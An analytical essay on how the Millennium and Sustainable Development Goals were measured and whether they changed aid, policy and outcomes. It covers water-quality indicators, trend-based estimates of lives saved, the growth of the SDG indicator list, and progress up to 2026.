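WHO and UNICEF tracked the target of halving the share of people without safe drinking water by counting those who used an "improved" source, such as a piped supply, a borehole or a protected well. According to *Status of Water Safety Plan Development and Implementation in Uganda*, the share of the world's people using an improved source rose from 76 per cent in 1990 to 91 per cent in 2015. In 2012 the UN announced that the world had met the target five years early.

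The indicator did not measure water quality, but WHO and UNICEF tested it in a 2004–2005 pilot project, at roughly 1,600 sources in each of five countries. Onda, LoBuglio and Bartram (2012), in *Global Access to Safe Water*, used the results to re-estimate progress. In Jordan, 99.9 per cent of piped supplies were free of bacteria that indicate faecal contamination, compared with 77 per cent in Nigeria. In Nicaragua, only 34 per cent of improved sources other than piped supplies were free of these bacteria. If 100 Nicaraguans switched from rivers to these sources, the indicator would count all 100 as gaining safe water, but on average only 34 would get it. In Tajikistan, only 44 per cent of the springs classed as protected had adequate protection.

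Onda and colleagues then predicted contamination in other countries from statistics such as income, rainfall and the quality of government. They estimated that about 1 billion of the 5.8 billion people using improved sources in 2010 were getting contaminated water. Adding the 783 million people with unimproved sources brought the number without safe water to 1.8 billion.

| People without safe water, per cent of world population | 1990 | 2010 | Target for 2015 |
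|---|---|---|---|
| Official count, by type of source | 23 | 11 | 12 |
| Contaminated sources also counted as unsafe | 37 | 28 | 18 |
| Sources at high risk of contamination also counted as unsafe | 53 | 47 | 26 |

The share of people without safe water had more than halved by the official count. With contamination taken into account, it had fallen by only about a quarter, and the world was 10 percentage points short of the target.

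Onda and colleagues based their global figure on formulas fitted to only four or five countries. But Bain, Cronk and colleagues (2014) also arrived at 1.8 billion people in *Global assessment of exposure to faecal contamination through drinking water*, using 345 studies and more than 133,000 water samples. They borrowed part of the earlier method, so the two estimates are not fully independent. They found contamination to be worst in Africa, where they estimated that 58 per cent of samples from rural piped supplies were contaminated.

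These studies show that the indicator exaggerated progress. They do not show that governments let water quality slip to meet the target, because Onda and colleagues had no test results from 1990 and assumed that each type of source had been as dirty then as in 2004 and 2005. The evidence for such neglect is an argument about incentives. Bain, Gundry and colleagues point out in *Accounting for water quality in monitoring access to safe drinking-water* that the indicator encouraged governments to install new sources but gave them no reason to maintain the quality of old ones. Repairing a leaking pipe next to a latrine, for example, would not have improved a district's official figures.

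Both teams also accept that the UN had little choice in 2001, because there were too few water tests to set a global baseline. The indicator still had some value. Bain, Cronk and colleagues (2014) found in *Fecal Contamination of Drinking-Water in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* that improved sources offer some protection, though many are still contaminated.

The definition also made water look good because a tap shared by a neighbourhood counted as improved water, while sanitation had to be available to the individual household. The UN declared the sanitation target seriously off track in the same year that it declared the water target met. *Does Global Progress on Sanitation Really Lag behind Water?* examines how much of the apparent "sanitation crisis" this difference in definition explains.

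### Water under the SDG definition

The SDGs replaced the indicator with the share of people using "safely managed" drinking water. This water must come from an improved source on the premises, be available when needed, and be free of faeces and the most important chemical contaminants. UNICEF's *Progress on household drinking water, sanitation and hygiene 2000-2024* (2025) estimates that 68 per cent of people had such water in 2015, compared with 91 per cent under the old indicator. About 1.7 billion people met the old definition but not the new one, although some of them had clean water that was too far away or often cut off. By 2024 the share with safely managed water had risen to 74 per cent, leaving 2.1 billion people without it.

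Even that may be too optimistic. In 2024, researchers led by Esther Greenwood of Eawag, a Swiss water research institute, estimated that more than 4 billion people lacked safely managed water. The most common reason was faecal contamination, which affected almost half the population of low- and middle-income countries.

Greenwood told Semafor that the difference arises partly because the team looked at individual households, while the UN figures seem to combine averages for whole populations. Suppose that 70 per cent of households have clean water and 70 per cent have water at home. The share with both could be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Assuming that they overlap completely gives 70 per cent, which is too high if some households have only one of the two.

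### Other diseases and the slum target

The MDGs' disease goal named HIV/AIDS, malaria and "other major diseases", but of these others only tuberculosis had indicators. The indicators left out chronic conditions such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes. They also left out the neglected tropical diseases, infections such as river blindness and sleeping sickness that mostly affect poor people.

If the MDGs drew aid away from chronic and neglected diseases, the share of health aid for those diseases should have fallen once the goals were in place. Comparing aid with deaths is a weaker test. Chronic diseases look badly neglected in such a comparison because they kill far more people than HIV, malaria and tuberculosis combined, but donors had reasons to favour infections before 2001, including the low cost of preventing many of them.

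The slum target was modest and its indicator was poor. According to Fukuda-Parr and colleagues, a study by Cohen found that the target would reach only about 5 per cent of the people concerned. Cohen also argues that the target reduced the problems of cities to housing and toilets, neglecting jobs and economic growth.

Some critics claim that the target encouraged governments to evict people. The official list of 2008 tracked the share of city dwellers living in slums, and identified slum households by poor water, poor sanitation, overcrowding or flimsy building materials. It no longer included security of tenure, which had been an indicator in 2001. A government could therefore improve its figure by demolishing a slum and driving the residents out of the city. However, governments were clearing slums long before 2001, often because the land was valuable. To show that the target made things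 worse, critics would need evidence that it increased evictions or that officials evicted people to meet it.

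## 2011 to 2018: Did the goals change anything?

Critics who say the MDGs diverted effort from other problems and supporters who credit them with saving lives both assume that the list changed how donors and governments behaved. Several researchers tested that assumption between 2011 and 2018. Their answers depend on whether they looked at aid, at government plans and budgets, or at results.

### Aid, plans and budgets

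The evidence that the goals changed anything is strongest for aid. In *More Money or More Development*, Kenny and Sumner (2011) report that aid stagnated in the 1990s, then grew from $72 billion in 2000 to $128 billion in 2009. Aid to sub-Saharan Africa rose from $12 billion to $42 billion. They think the MDGs may have contributed, although aid was no larger a share of rich countries' income in 2009 than in 1991.

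They found much less change in what poor countries did themselves. The World Bank scores low-income countries' policies and institutions on a six-point scale, and no region's average rose by more than 0.2 between 2005 and 2009. (The scores start four years after the list appeared, so they could miss an early response.) The share of national income that governments spent on health and education showed no clear trend either. These budgets matter more than aid, since low-income countries spent about $41 per person on health and education, while donors spent about $7.50.

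Elham Seyedsayamdost, a political scientist, examined the development strategies that 50 countries adopted after 2005. Green's *Have the Millennium Development Goals affected governments' policies and spending?* summarises her 2015 draft. Thirty-two of the countries either adopted the goals as planning tools or adapted them to local conditions. The countries that did neither were all middle-income and depended least on aid. But governments that left the goals out of their plans were just as likely to raise their health budgets afterwards as those that included them.

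This is the most direct evidence that the list changed documents more than spending. It isn't conclusive, because the governments that ignored the goals were richer and could more easily afford to spend more on health anyway. Health budgets also don't show shifts within the health service, such as nurses moving from hospitals to vaccination campaigns.

Oxfam's *Putting Progress at Risk?* attributes rapid progress on the MDGs to recent increases in government spending. That can be true even if the goals did not cause the increases. According to the UN's economics department (UN DESA 2015), world growth rose from 2000 until the financial crisis, and many developing countries used the opportunity to spend more on social services.

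In a 2014 survey described in AidData's *Realizing Agenda 2030*, policymakers said the MDGs were influential in setting national priorities. But they also regarded the goals as largely complementary to their own agendas, so their governments may have had little reason to change course.

### When progress sped up

If the goals improved results, progress should have sped up after 2000. Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, tested this on 19 MDG indicators, mostly with yearly figures for 1990 to 2010. The test fits each indicator with a trend that can change once:

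log(y) = β₀ + β₁·t + β₂·I + β₃·S

Here y is the indicator and t is the year. I is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, and S is the number of years since the change. β₂ measures a sudden jump and β₃ measures a change in pace. Friedman tried every year from 1992 to 2008 as the date of the change and kept the one that fitted best. An acceleration that began before 2001 cannot have resulted from the goals.

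Across all developing countries, progress sped up on six of the 19 indicators in 2000 or earlier and on only one, the burden of debt payments, after that. The test was run for all developing countries and for only the poorest, each with and without countries that had an unusually strong influence on the result. Debt burden was the only indicator on which progress sped up after 2000 in all four versions. Progress on infant deaths, under-five deaths and HIV infection sped up between 1996 and 2000.

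Friedman ran the same test on nine statistics that were not on the list, including crop production, military spending and deaths from lung cancer. None of them sped up before 2001. So subjects on the list were more likely to have been speeding up before 2001, as one would expect if the drafters picked subjects that agencies were already working on.

The nine statistics are also a rough test for neglect. None of those Friedman could analyse slowed after 2000. The most relevant are food and crop production, because farming's share of aid had been falling. But Friedman chose the nine largely because data were available, and would have preferred child marriage, child labour and heart disease, which are much closer to what critics say the goals neglected.

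The dates are less certain than they look because statisticians had filled in many of the yearly figures by interpolation. This can blur the timing of a change by a few years, and several of the changes fall in 1999 or 2000. Friedman also had to leave out maternal deaths, undernourishment and primary school completion because there wasn't enough yearly data.

McArthur and Rasmussen (2017), in *Change of Pace*, object to judging the goals by the date when progress starts to speed up. Suppose a death rate normally falls by 3 per cent a year. The pace drops to 1 per cent in the early 1990s, starts to recover in 1995, passes 3 per cent in 2001 and settles at 5 per cent. Friedman's test might date the change to 1995 and give the goals no credit, although the pace exceeded the old 3 per cent only after 2000. Friedman accepts that the goals could have sustained an earlier acceleration or prevented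 a slowdown.

### Lives saved compared with earlier trends

McArthur and Rasmussen instead asked how 2015 would have looked if developing countries had kept to their earlier pace. McArthur had managed the UN Millennium Project, which advised on how to meet the goals, and they disclose this in the paper. They measured the earlier pace over two periods, 1990 to 2000 and 1996 to 2001. The later period is a harder test because it leaves out the early 1990s, when progress on child deaths was unusually slow.

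An estimated 21.0 to 29.7 million more people survived to 2015 than if nothing had changed. The total combines four estimates with quite different assumptions.

| Deaths avoided | Millions | Assumed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Children under five | 8.8 to 17.3 | Death rates keep falling at their earlier pace |
| Mothers | 0.4 to 0.6 | Death rates keep falling at their earlier pace |
| HIV/AIDS | 8.7 | Nobody gets antiretroviral treatment |
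| Tuberculosis | 3.1 | The number of deaths stays at its 2001 level |

More than half of the lower total comes from the HIV and tuberculosis figures, which are not based on an earlier trend. The HIV figure is a high estimate of what changed, because seven developing countries, including Brazil, were already treating more than 5 per cent of infected people by 2000. The tuberculosis assumption is more conservative, because deaths had been rising in many countries.

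About two thirds of the extra survivors were in sub-Saharan Africa, and only about a fifth in China and India. Child deaths fell faster after 2000 than in the 1990s in 56 of 65 low-income countries but in only 38 of 89 middle-income ones. This fits Seyedsayamdost's finding that poor, aid-dependent governments were the most likely to adopt the goals. Another, simpler explanation is that poor countries had been making slow progress and had more room to speed up.

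Several listed subjects did not speed up:

- **Water.** About 99 million fewer people had an improved source in 2015 than if the pace of the 1990s had continued, even though the world met the target early.
- **Sanitation.** About 19 million more people had access, which is a tiny change among 6.3 billion.
- **Hunger.** Between 100 and 169 million more people were undernourished than on the earlier trend, almost entirely because progress slowed in India and China. The average country did speed up.
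- **Forests and protected land.** The growth of forests sped up in only 37 of 150 countries, and developing countries lost more than 700,000 square kilometres of forest in total. Protected land showed no general acceleration either.

McArthur and Rasmussen estimate that 59 to 111 million more children completed primary school by 2013 than would have if the earlier trend had continued. But UNESCO's completion rates rose no faster after 2000 than before. The results may conflict because McArthur and Rasmussen used a World Bank series that reports a gross rate, which counts pupils of any age.

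The results changed only slightly in the version that McArthur and Rasmussen published in a journal in 2018, according to Brookings' *Taking stock once more of the Millennium Development Goal era*.

### What extending a trend can show

Child mortality shows how much these estimates depend on the choice of trend. McArthur and Rasmussen calculate that the under-five death rate in the average low-income country fell by 2.01 per cent a year from 1990 to 2000, 3.16 per cent a year from 1996 to 2001, and 4.34 per cent a year from 2000 to 2015. At the 2000 to 2015 rate, a country with 150 deaths per 1,000 births in 2000 would have had about 77 in 2015. It would have had about 111 if the 1990 to 2000 trend had continued, and about 93 if the 1996 to 2001 trend had continued.

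| Path after 2000 | Deaths per 1,000 births in 2015 | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| What happened (4.34 per cent a year) | 77 | |
| Pace of 1990–2000 (2.01 per cent a year) | 111 | 34 |
| Pace of 1996–2001 (3.16 per cent a year) | 93 | 16 |
| Pace of 1990–2000 as a straight line (3.4 deaths a year) | 99 | 22 |

Moving the baseline by a few years halves the estimated gain. Treating the same decade's trend as a straight line instead of a constant percentage fall reduces the gain by about a third. McArthur and Rasmussen have good reason to use percentages for death rates, since each further cut tends to need more advanced medicine. They use straight lines for water and schooling.

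All three alternative paths hold the pace constant after 2000, but it was already rising in the late 1990s. If it would have kept rising to 4.34 per cent without the goals, the goals saved nobody in this example. If it would have fallen back to the 1990s average or lower, they may have saved more than the cautious estimate implies. Data from before 2000 cannot show which would have happened.

Revisions to the data can also be as large as the effect. The UN first put the under-five death rate in developing countries at 66 per 1,000 births in 2009 and later lowered the estimate to 58. McArthur and Rasmussen calculate that the earlier trend would have led to 65, so the gap between the trend and the revised rate is 7 deaths per 1,000 births, smaller than the revision of 8.

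Kenny and Sumner used a method that depends less on what any one country did in the 1990s. They took decades of data from many countries and estimated how a country's level on an indicator usually relates to its level ten years earlier. They used that relationship to make predictions, which they compared with the latest figures, from 2008 or 2009. The population-weighted averages were modestly better than predicted, at least by then. The child death rate was 51 per 1,000 against a prediction of 54, the maternal death ratio was 203 per 100,000 against 221, and primary school completion was 81 per cent against 76. But only about half of developing countries beat their prediction on child deaths, and only a third did on maternal deaths.

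These comparisons show that not everything continued as before. Child deaths in poor countries clearly fell faster than they had in the 1990s. McArthur and Rasmussen say they have not tested whether the goals were the cause.

McArthur and Rasmussen argue that economic growth, the obvious rival explanation, would have to account for why progress on child survival sped up so much more than progress on access to water. Aid explains that difference better, since aid for health and HIV grew far more than aid for water. But water was on the list too, so aid seems to have mattered more than being listed.

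### The Power of Numbers case studies

The most critical assessment of the goals comes from the Power of Numbers project, a set of 11 specialist studies summarised by Fukuda-Parr and colleagues. The specialists looked mainly at the global level, asking how each goal had affected the priorities of donors and international agencies and changed the way people think about development. They judged the results against human rights principles and the priorities of "human development", an approach that values what people can do and be as well as their income. The effects varied considerably, but in all 11 studies the specialists concluded that the goal they examined had diverted attention from other important objectives.

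The method made a score of 11 out of 11 likely, because human rights and human development cover far more than any short list could, so every goal was bound to fall short of that standard. A case study can show that a subject matters, that the list omits it, and that it received little attention after 2001. To show that the list diverted effort, a study must also estimate what would have happened without the list, and the project had no comparison group. All 11 studies share that gap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 11 independent tests would be.

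The studies are better evidence of how a list can narrow people's thinking. For instance, they trace how a broad agenda on women's rights became a target for school enrolment, a change that aid or mortality figures could not reveal. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues don't reject targets either, and call target-setting a valuable but "limited and blunt tool".

In the World Bank's *Comments on Synthesis Paper* (2014), Punam Chuhan-Pole objected that the project lacked rigorous or conclusive evidence for its suggestion that the MDGs had done harm. She also asked why its findings differed from those of several studies that had found little effect on policy, and whether another set of goals would have worked better. These are fair objections, but if the goals barely affected policy, little of the progress can be credited to them either.

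Chuhan-Pole also thought the project overlooked the MDGs' achievements, which included putting poverty at the centre of the international agenda and increasing the demand for statistics. Her main example of progress was China, where the poverty rate fell from 60 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent in 2010. This is a weak example because much of the fall came before the goals. McArthur and Rasmussen estimate that China had 22 million more poor people in 2013 than it would have had if poverty had kept falling at its 1990 to 2002 pace, but 157 million fewer than if it had kept falling at the slower pace of 1996 to 2002.

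### Whether the list was worth having

People who think the list distorted priorities have good evidence about what it contained and how donors and planners used it, but little measured evidence that the omitted items suffered. In aid, schooling and health, most omitted items kept improving, and where they lagged, another explanation usually fits about as well.

The evidence on timing best supports the view that the list mostly followed changes already under way. Friedman's dates support this view, as does Nattrass's argument that HIV campaigners shaped the goals more than the goals shaped HIV funding. The Global Fund made its first grants and the United States launched its own large treatment programme in 2003, four years before HIV treatment became an MDG target. But Friedman's date of about 1997 for HIV refers to the share of people infected, so it is weak evidence about treatment. The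 number of people in treatment grew mostly after 2005 and passed 15 million by 2015.

This view fits the record on child deaths in Africa less well. The average country there cut its child death rate by 2.1 per cent a year from 1996 to 2001 and by 4.1 per cent a year afterwards. Even if the goals started no new efforts, they may have helped to sustain earlier ones. Campaigners for newborn health, for example, used the child mortality target to win support.

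Even if the goals accounted for only a tenth of the lower estimate of extra child survivors, they would have saved 880,000 lives. The losses found so far are small and uncertain, so it is more likely than not that the list did more good than harm, if it had much effect at all.

That judgement is provisional because nobody has added up the losses. McArthur and Rasmussen counted gains and setbacks only on subjects the goals covered, and Kenny and Sumner state that they did not examine whether other areas suffered. Even a full count would not settle how to weigh a child's life against a year of secondary schooling or a safer water supply.

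It is also impossible to observe what donors and governments would have done after 2001 without the goals. Friedman proposed comparing countries that rely heavily on aid with countries that do not, but did not make the comparison. If the goals worked mainly through donors, both their benefits and their side effects should be larger in the countries that rely on aid. The comparison would be imperfect, because these countries are also poorer, and some had been through wars or severe HIV epidemics.

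## 2012 to 2026: The longer list of the Sustainable Development Goals

By 2012 critics of the MDGs wanted a new list of goals that left out less, and environmental negotiators wanted goals for subjects such as the climate and the oceans. In June 2012 governments at the Rio+20 conference in Rio de Janeiro agreed to write such goals. The two projects merged into the SDGs, so critics of the MDGs were only partly responsible for the length of the new list, which has 17 goals and 169 targets.

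### How the list grew

A small group of officials had drawn up the MDGs in months, whereas the SDGs took three years and any government could take part. According to the IAEG-SDGs, a working group of governments drafted the goals over 13 sessions, ending in September 2014, and the rest of the agreement was settled in another eight sessions in 2015. Campaigners, companies and academics also contributed, and a UN survey on people's priorities drew more than 7 million responses.

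The governments at Rio had asked for goals that were "concise and easy to communicate" and limited in number (quoted in Fukuda-Parr and colleagues). The High-Level Panel of eminent persons suggested 12 goals in 2013, but the working group ended up with 17. Each government had an incentive to accept the others' targets, because an extra target did it little harm and opposing one could endanger its own. By 2015 governments were writing that the number of targets showed the "scale and ambition" of the agenda.

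Statisticians had little influence on the targets. They sent the working group 29 technical notes and advised it to choose numerical targets with deadlines, based on past trends. But governments entered the final talks on the understanding that they would make no substantive changes to the draft, and afterwards they treated the targets as a political balance that technical staff should not disturb. The statisticians then had nine months to find indicators for the agreed targets.

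The group choosing the indicators started from 304 proposals and received more than 12,000 comments from over 400 organisations. It had hoped for one indicator per target, but many targets covered several things, and the first full list had 230 indicators. Some members had instructions from their governments to oppose politically sensitive indicators, and some international agencies got national ministries to lobby for indicators whose methods the group doubted.

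### Which omissions the SDGs repaired

The new list covers most of the subjects that critics had said were missing from the old one.

| Subject | In the MDGs | In the SDGs |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality | One indicator, no target | Goal 10, including faster income growth for the poorest 40 per cent than for the country as a whole |
| Energy | Nothing on access | Goal 7, including modern energy for everyone |
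| Decent work | A target from 2007, with no deadline | Goal 8, including decent work for all by 2030 |
| Justice and governance | A commitment to good governance, with no indicator | Goal 16, including the rule of law, corruption and basic freedoms |
| Learning | Youth literacy only | Share of pupils who reach a minimum level in reading and mathematics |
| Drinking water | Type of source | "Safely managed" water, which must also be clean |
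| Groups hidden by averages | Few breakdowns | Figures by income, sex, age, race, ethnicity, migration status, disability and location, and a pledge to "leave no one behind" |

The breakdowns by group have the best-documented link to criticism of the MDGs. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues note that UN statisticians had added "possible to disaggregate" to their requirements for indicators in response to complaints that the MDGs hid inequality. They also describe the High-Level Panel's proposal on reproductive health and rights as an acknowledgement that the MDGs had left the subject out. The new water indicator fixed a fault that WHO and UNICEF had known about since their tests in 2004 and 2005.

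The goals on climate, oceans, ecosystems and consumption come more from the environmental negotiations. Governments at Rio+20 had asked for a list that covered environmental protection, social equity and economic growth together. Some indicators came from other agreements that governments were negotiating at about the same time, such as the Paris Agreement on climate change and the Sendai Framework on disasters. The energy goal could have come from either the development or the environmental negotiations, since energy matters both to people without electricity and to anyone trying to cut emissions.

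Bargaining probably explains much of the wording. The High-Level Panel had proposed a target on "good jobs" and a goal on "governance", and Fukuda-Parr and colleagues noticed that it had avoided the stronger phrases "decent work" and "democratic governance". The final list has "decent work" in the title of Goal 8, but Goal 16 does not mention democracy. One of Goal 16's indicators does count killings, kidnappings and arbitrary detentions of journalists, so people can use that figure to hold a government to account if anybody reports it.

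A subject can also be on the list while its targets and indicators leave out much of it. Suppose that the poorest 40 per cent of a country receive 15 of every 100 units of income and the richest tenth receive 30. Total income then grows by 20 per cent, the income of the poorest 40 per cent by 22 per cent, and that of the richest tenth by 40 per cent. The country has met the target on the incomes of the poor, because they grew faster than total income, yet the richest tenth's share has risen from 30 per cent to 35 per cent at the expense of the people in between. The United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026) reports a similar pattern worldwide, in which income growth has favoured the poor in nearly 60 per cent of countries but workers' share of world income has been falling for a decade.

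Some omissions remain. Stillbirths, for example, have no target or indicator in the SDGs either.

### Criteria for choosing indicators

Fukuda-Parr and colleagues wrote their note while the working group was still meeting, using the 11 case studies from the Power of Numbers project. They thought the MDGs had gone wrong partly because people used one list for several purposes that need different lists, and they set out what each purpose requires.

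| Purpose | Suitable targets | Suitable indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Winning political support | Few, memorable and ambitious, stated as concrete results | Numbers that allow comparison between countries |
| Monitoring progress | Realistic results that stand in for broader aims | Frequent measurements, with breakdowns by group |
| Holding governments to account for human rights | Results, but also laws, budgets and policies, tied to international standards | Frequent enough to judge a particular administration, with breakdowns by sex, ethnicity and income |
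| Planning programmes | Broad and comprehensive, including institutions and reforms | Local data that respond to policy |

They also wanted indicators that officials could not easily misread or satisfy in harmful ways. Like Langford and Winkler, they thought a lack of data should not keep a subject off the list.

Governments and statisticians later made several of these changes, though others were also asking for them and there is no sign that this note persuaded anyone. The SDGs call for data broken down by group. Besides results, they cover some laws and budgets, such as whether a country's laws guarantee access to reproductive health care and how much of its budget goes to essential services. In 2017 the UN also adopted 83 indicators that did not yet have an agreed method of measurement, which the drafters of the MDGs would almost never have allowed.

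The SDGs also have many targets without numbers. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues had wanted some such targets for aims that are hard to describe well with numbers, but most of those in the SDGs are simply vague.

Other parts of the advice had no effect. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues called the maternal mortality ratio "wholly inappropriate" for monitoring or national planning, but it is still the main indicator for maternal health. Governments also did not write separate lists for separate purposes. Like the MDGs, the SDGs serve as a campaign slogan, a monitoring system and a planning framework at once, though national and regional lists of indicators alongside the global one partly meet this objection.

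### A short list or a long one

The usual argument for a long list is that a short one tends to leave out subjects that are already neglected, as the MDGs did. A long list is also closer to what a ministry has to do, and it can create knowledge. The IAEG-SDGs credits the goals with speeding up international standards for measuring violence against children and deaths in conflict. Campaign groups had helped get the conflict indicator onto the list even though it was hard to measure.

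People who prefer a short list reply that officials have limited attention. The IAEG-SDGs, whose members have spent a decade running the long list, write that its length "risked diluting attention" and made progress harder to explain. Monitoring it was also expensive. A 2015 estimate put the cost at $1 billion a year, and a 2016 estimate put it at nearly $3 billion a year for low- and middle-income countries, even without the indicators that had no method of measurement. Most of the extra money that statisticians expected never arrived.

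A simple calculation shows the trade-off in lengthening a list. Suppose a government divides 100 units of effort among 20 services of equal worth. With the same diminishing returns as in the first section's example, the effort each service gets is proportional to the square of the weight the government gives it. Without a list, every service has a weight of 1 and gets 5 units. Because ministers have limited attention, a list adds a total weight of 4 however long it is, divided equally among its targets.

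| Services on the list | Effort on each listed service | Effort on each omitted service |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.0 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| All 20 | 5.0 | – |

Lengthening the list from 4 services to 16 cuts the number of neglected services from 16 to 4. But each listed service then gains only 8 per cent instead of 150 per cent, and listing all 20 services has the same effect as having no list.

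The calculation assumes that all the services deserve equal effort and that total effort is fixed, so any partial list does harm. Defenders of the MDGs would say that child survival and primary schooling deserved more than they had been getting, and that the list brought in new money. The assumption of limited attention may also be wrong. If each target on the longer list drew effort as strongly as targets did on the short one, the 16 listed services would get 5.9 units each and the four omitted ones 1.5 each. A service left off the long list would then fare worse than one left off the short list.

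### Grading the indicators

The statisticians dealt with the shortage of data by sorting the indicators into tiers. A Tier I indicator has an agreed method and regular data covering at least half of the countries and at least half of the population in every region where it applies. A Tier II indicator has an agreed method but no regular data. A Tier III indicator has no method yet. The counts below come from the group's review of the decade and from IAEG-SDGs' *Report of the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* (2024).

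| | Tier I | Tier II | Tier III | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At adoption | 83 | 59 | 83 | 5 | 230 |
| December 2019 | 116 | 92 | 20 | 4 | 232 |
| November 2024 | 161 | 62 | 0 | 8 | 231 |
| November 2025 | 165 | 61 | 0 | 8 | 234 |

The Sustainable Development Goals are good evidence that listing a subject gets it measured. Within about four years of the list's adoption, statisticians had found methods for most of the 83 indicators that had lacked one, and by the end of 2020 they had found methods for the rest or removed them from the list. According to the United Nations, the share of indicators with good coverage across countries rose from about a third to almost 70 per cent.

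An indicator can be in the top tier even if nearly half of the countries in a region report nothing. Where data are missing, a subject can be overlooked again even though it is now on the list. The UN's headline progress figures cover only the 139 targets with trend data, so poor results on the other 30 do not lower them. If officials use these figures to decide what needs attention, those 30 targets have no effect on the decision.

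The data gaps are largest for gender equality, cities, climate action, and peace and justice, where fewer than a third of the indicators have enough data to show a trend. The MDGs omitted most of what these four goals cover or reduced it to a narrow target. Access to energy is an exception, because it was also missing from the MDGs but now has some of the best data. Homes with electricity are easier to count than corruption, and governments are more willing to count them.

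Data broken down by group have the same problem. The list calls for these breakdowns "where relevant", but they are expensive, and the statisticians soon advised countries to start with the groups that the targets name. Among countries that answered a UN survey, more than 70 per cent had a statistical programme for people with disabilities, but only 29 per cent had one for people displaced within their borders. In sub-Saharan Africa, just 15 per cent of countries had full funding for their national statistical plans in 2025.

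### The reviews of 2020 and 2025

The UN scheduled two full reviews of the indicators. The 2020 review removed the last indicators from Tier III, the category for those without an agreed method, which had held 20 at the end of 2019. Some had gained a method, and the review dropped others. One Goal 11 target, on helping the poorest countries build sustainable buildings from local materials, lost its only indicator and did not get another for five years.

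The rules for the 2025 review resembled those of 2001. A new indicator needed an agreed method and data for at least 40 per cent of countries and of the population across the regions where it applied, and the list was to stay about the same length. People sent in 68 proposals, including 23 for additional indicators. The IAEG-SDGs put 15 of them out for public consultation and recommended 11 changes, three of which were additions. The rules favoured subjects that somebody was already measuring, although with only five years left it made sense to refuse indicators that might not produce a figure before 2030.

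Several of the changes kept the wording of a target and made its indicator narrower:

- **Adult skills.** The old indicator was the share of people with a set level of functional literacy and numeracy. Its replacement is the ordinary literacy rate, a close relative of the one in the MDGs. Numeracy is still in the target, but the indicator no longer covers it.
- **Sustainable buildings.** The target in Goal 11 finally has an indicator again, but it counts aid for urban infrastructure of any kind.
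- **Sustainable tourism.** The target concerns tourism that creates jobs and promotes local culture. The new indicator counts everyone who works in tourism, whether or not the tourism is sustainable.

Each of these is better than no data. An imperfect literacy rate for most countries may well be more useful than a good test of adult skills that few countries carry out. But all of them repeat a fault of the MDGs, where an indicator stood for something much broader than it measured.

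The MDGs had tracked hunger through children's weight and people's calorie intake, which are poor measures of diet quality. The third addition is an indicator that measures the share of young children and of women who eat a minimum variety of foods. Fewer than a third of children aged 6 to 23 months eat that variety.

The group also recommended keeping indicators that still had little or no data. It added that if reporting did not improve by 2030, this might mean that countries did not see them as priorities or that they were too complex and costly. Either could become a reason to leave them off the next list. Dropping an indicator nobody needs would be fair, but a government can also fail to report on prisons or corruption because the results would embarrass it.

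### What governments did with the goals

A longer list can reduce neglect only if people act on it. In *The Sustainable Development Goals as a Transformative Force?* (Biermann, Hickmann and Sénit, 2022), 61 researchers assessed more than 3,000 studies of the SDGs' political effects and found mostly changes in language. Governments cited the goals in policy documents and reported on them at the UN, companies put them in annual reports, and campaigners used them to press for commitments.

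Changes in laws and institutions were much rarer. Many governments made a committee or a new unit responsible for the goals, but these often reproduced existing structures or had little power. The researchers found hardly any evidence that the goals had led governments, other than a few cities, to move significant amounts of money at home or in foreign aid. Some of the reforms credited to the SDGs had already been under way for years.

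Most of the studies could not separate cause from coincidence. Many assumed that if a policy matched the goals and came after 2015, the goals had caused it. That assumption should exaggerate the goals' influence, which makes the finding that they had little more convincing. But the researchers stopped collecting studies in April 2021, too soon to capture changes to laws or budgets that took five or six years. They also studied political effects, not whether people became healthier or better educated.

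Citing work by Forestier and Kim, Biermann and colleagues report that governments tend to carry out the goals on the longer list that they had already made a priority. Paraguay adopted its development plan for 2030 a year before the SDGs existed and never merged the two. Governments in both rich and poor countries have mostly put the social and economic goals ahead of the environmental ones, in line with their earlier policies. Four years after signing up to the goals, South Africa adopted an energy plan in which coal would still supply 59 per cent of its electricity in 2030.

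With 17 goals to choose from, almost any government can find a few that match what it is doing anyway. In the calculation above, the list would then add weight to the services that already had the most, and the services a government neglects would stay neglected despite being listed. The eight MDGs gave governments less room to choose, but governments were still selective. Most national poverty strategies of the 2000s gave hunger little attention, although it was part of the first MDG.

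The SDGs' weak effect on budgets may not be due to the length of the list. The MDG list was short, yet governments that put the MDGs in their national plans were no more likely to raise health spending than those that left them out. The MDGs' influence was clearest among donors, so donors are the best place to look for any loss of influence after 2015.

### Aid for the old priorities

If the longer list drew donors away from the subjects of the MDGs, those subjects should have received a smaller share of aid. One SDG indicator comes close to measuring this. It adds up grants for basic health, basic education, water and sanitation, food assistance and other basic social services.

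The United Nations puts grants for basic services at $19.1 billion in 2024, about the same as in 2015 after inflation, while total aid grew. A cut of 23.1 per cent in 2025 returned total aid to roughly its level in the SDGs' first years, so in 2024 it must have been around 30 per cent above that level. On these figures, the share of aid going to basic services fell by nearly a quarter.

Dilution would produce this pattern, but donors had other reasons for their spending. Part of the growth in aid went to Ukraine and to housing refugees in donor countries, which donors would have paid for under any list of goals. The year 2024 may also be a poor one to judge by, because aid for basic health had just fallen from a pandemic peak. It fell by $1.5 billion that year alone, while grants for water and sanitation rose by 7 per cent.

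### Progress up to 2026

By the UN's own account, only 15 per cent of the 139 targets with trend data are on track or already met, while 17 per cent show no progress and another 15 per cent have gone backwards. Counting the targets without trend data as well, about 12 per cent are known to be on track. *Publication of the Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026), from the UN-backed research network SDSN, puts the share of targets likely to be met at 16 per cent. Scoop's *88% Of Sustainable Development Targets Will Not Be Met* (2026) reports a UN projection that Asia and the Pacific will miss 103 of 117 measurable targets.

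These scores depend a good deal on revisions to the data. The Secretary-General's 2026 report put undernourishment at 8.2 per cent of the world's people in 2024, up from 7.7 per cent in 2015. The UN's main progress report, published in July with newer estimates, put it at 7.8 per cent in 2025 and raised the 2015 figure to 8.0 per cent. The newer figures showed a slight improvement since 2015 instead of a worsening, mostly because statisticians had revised the 2015 estimate.

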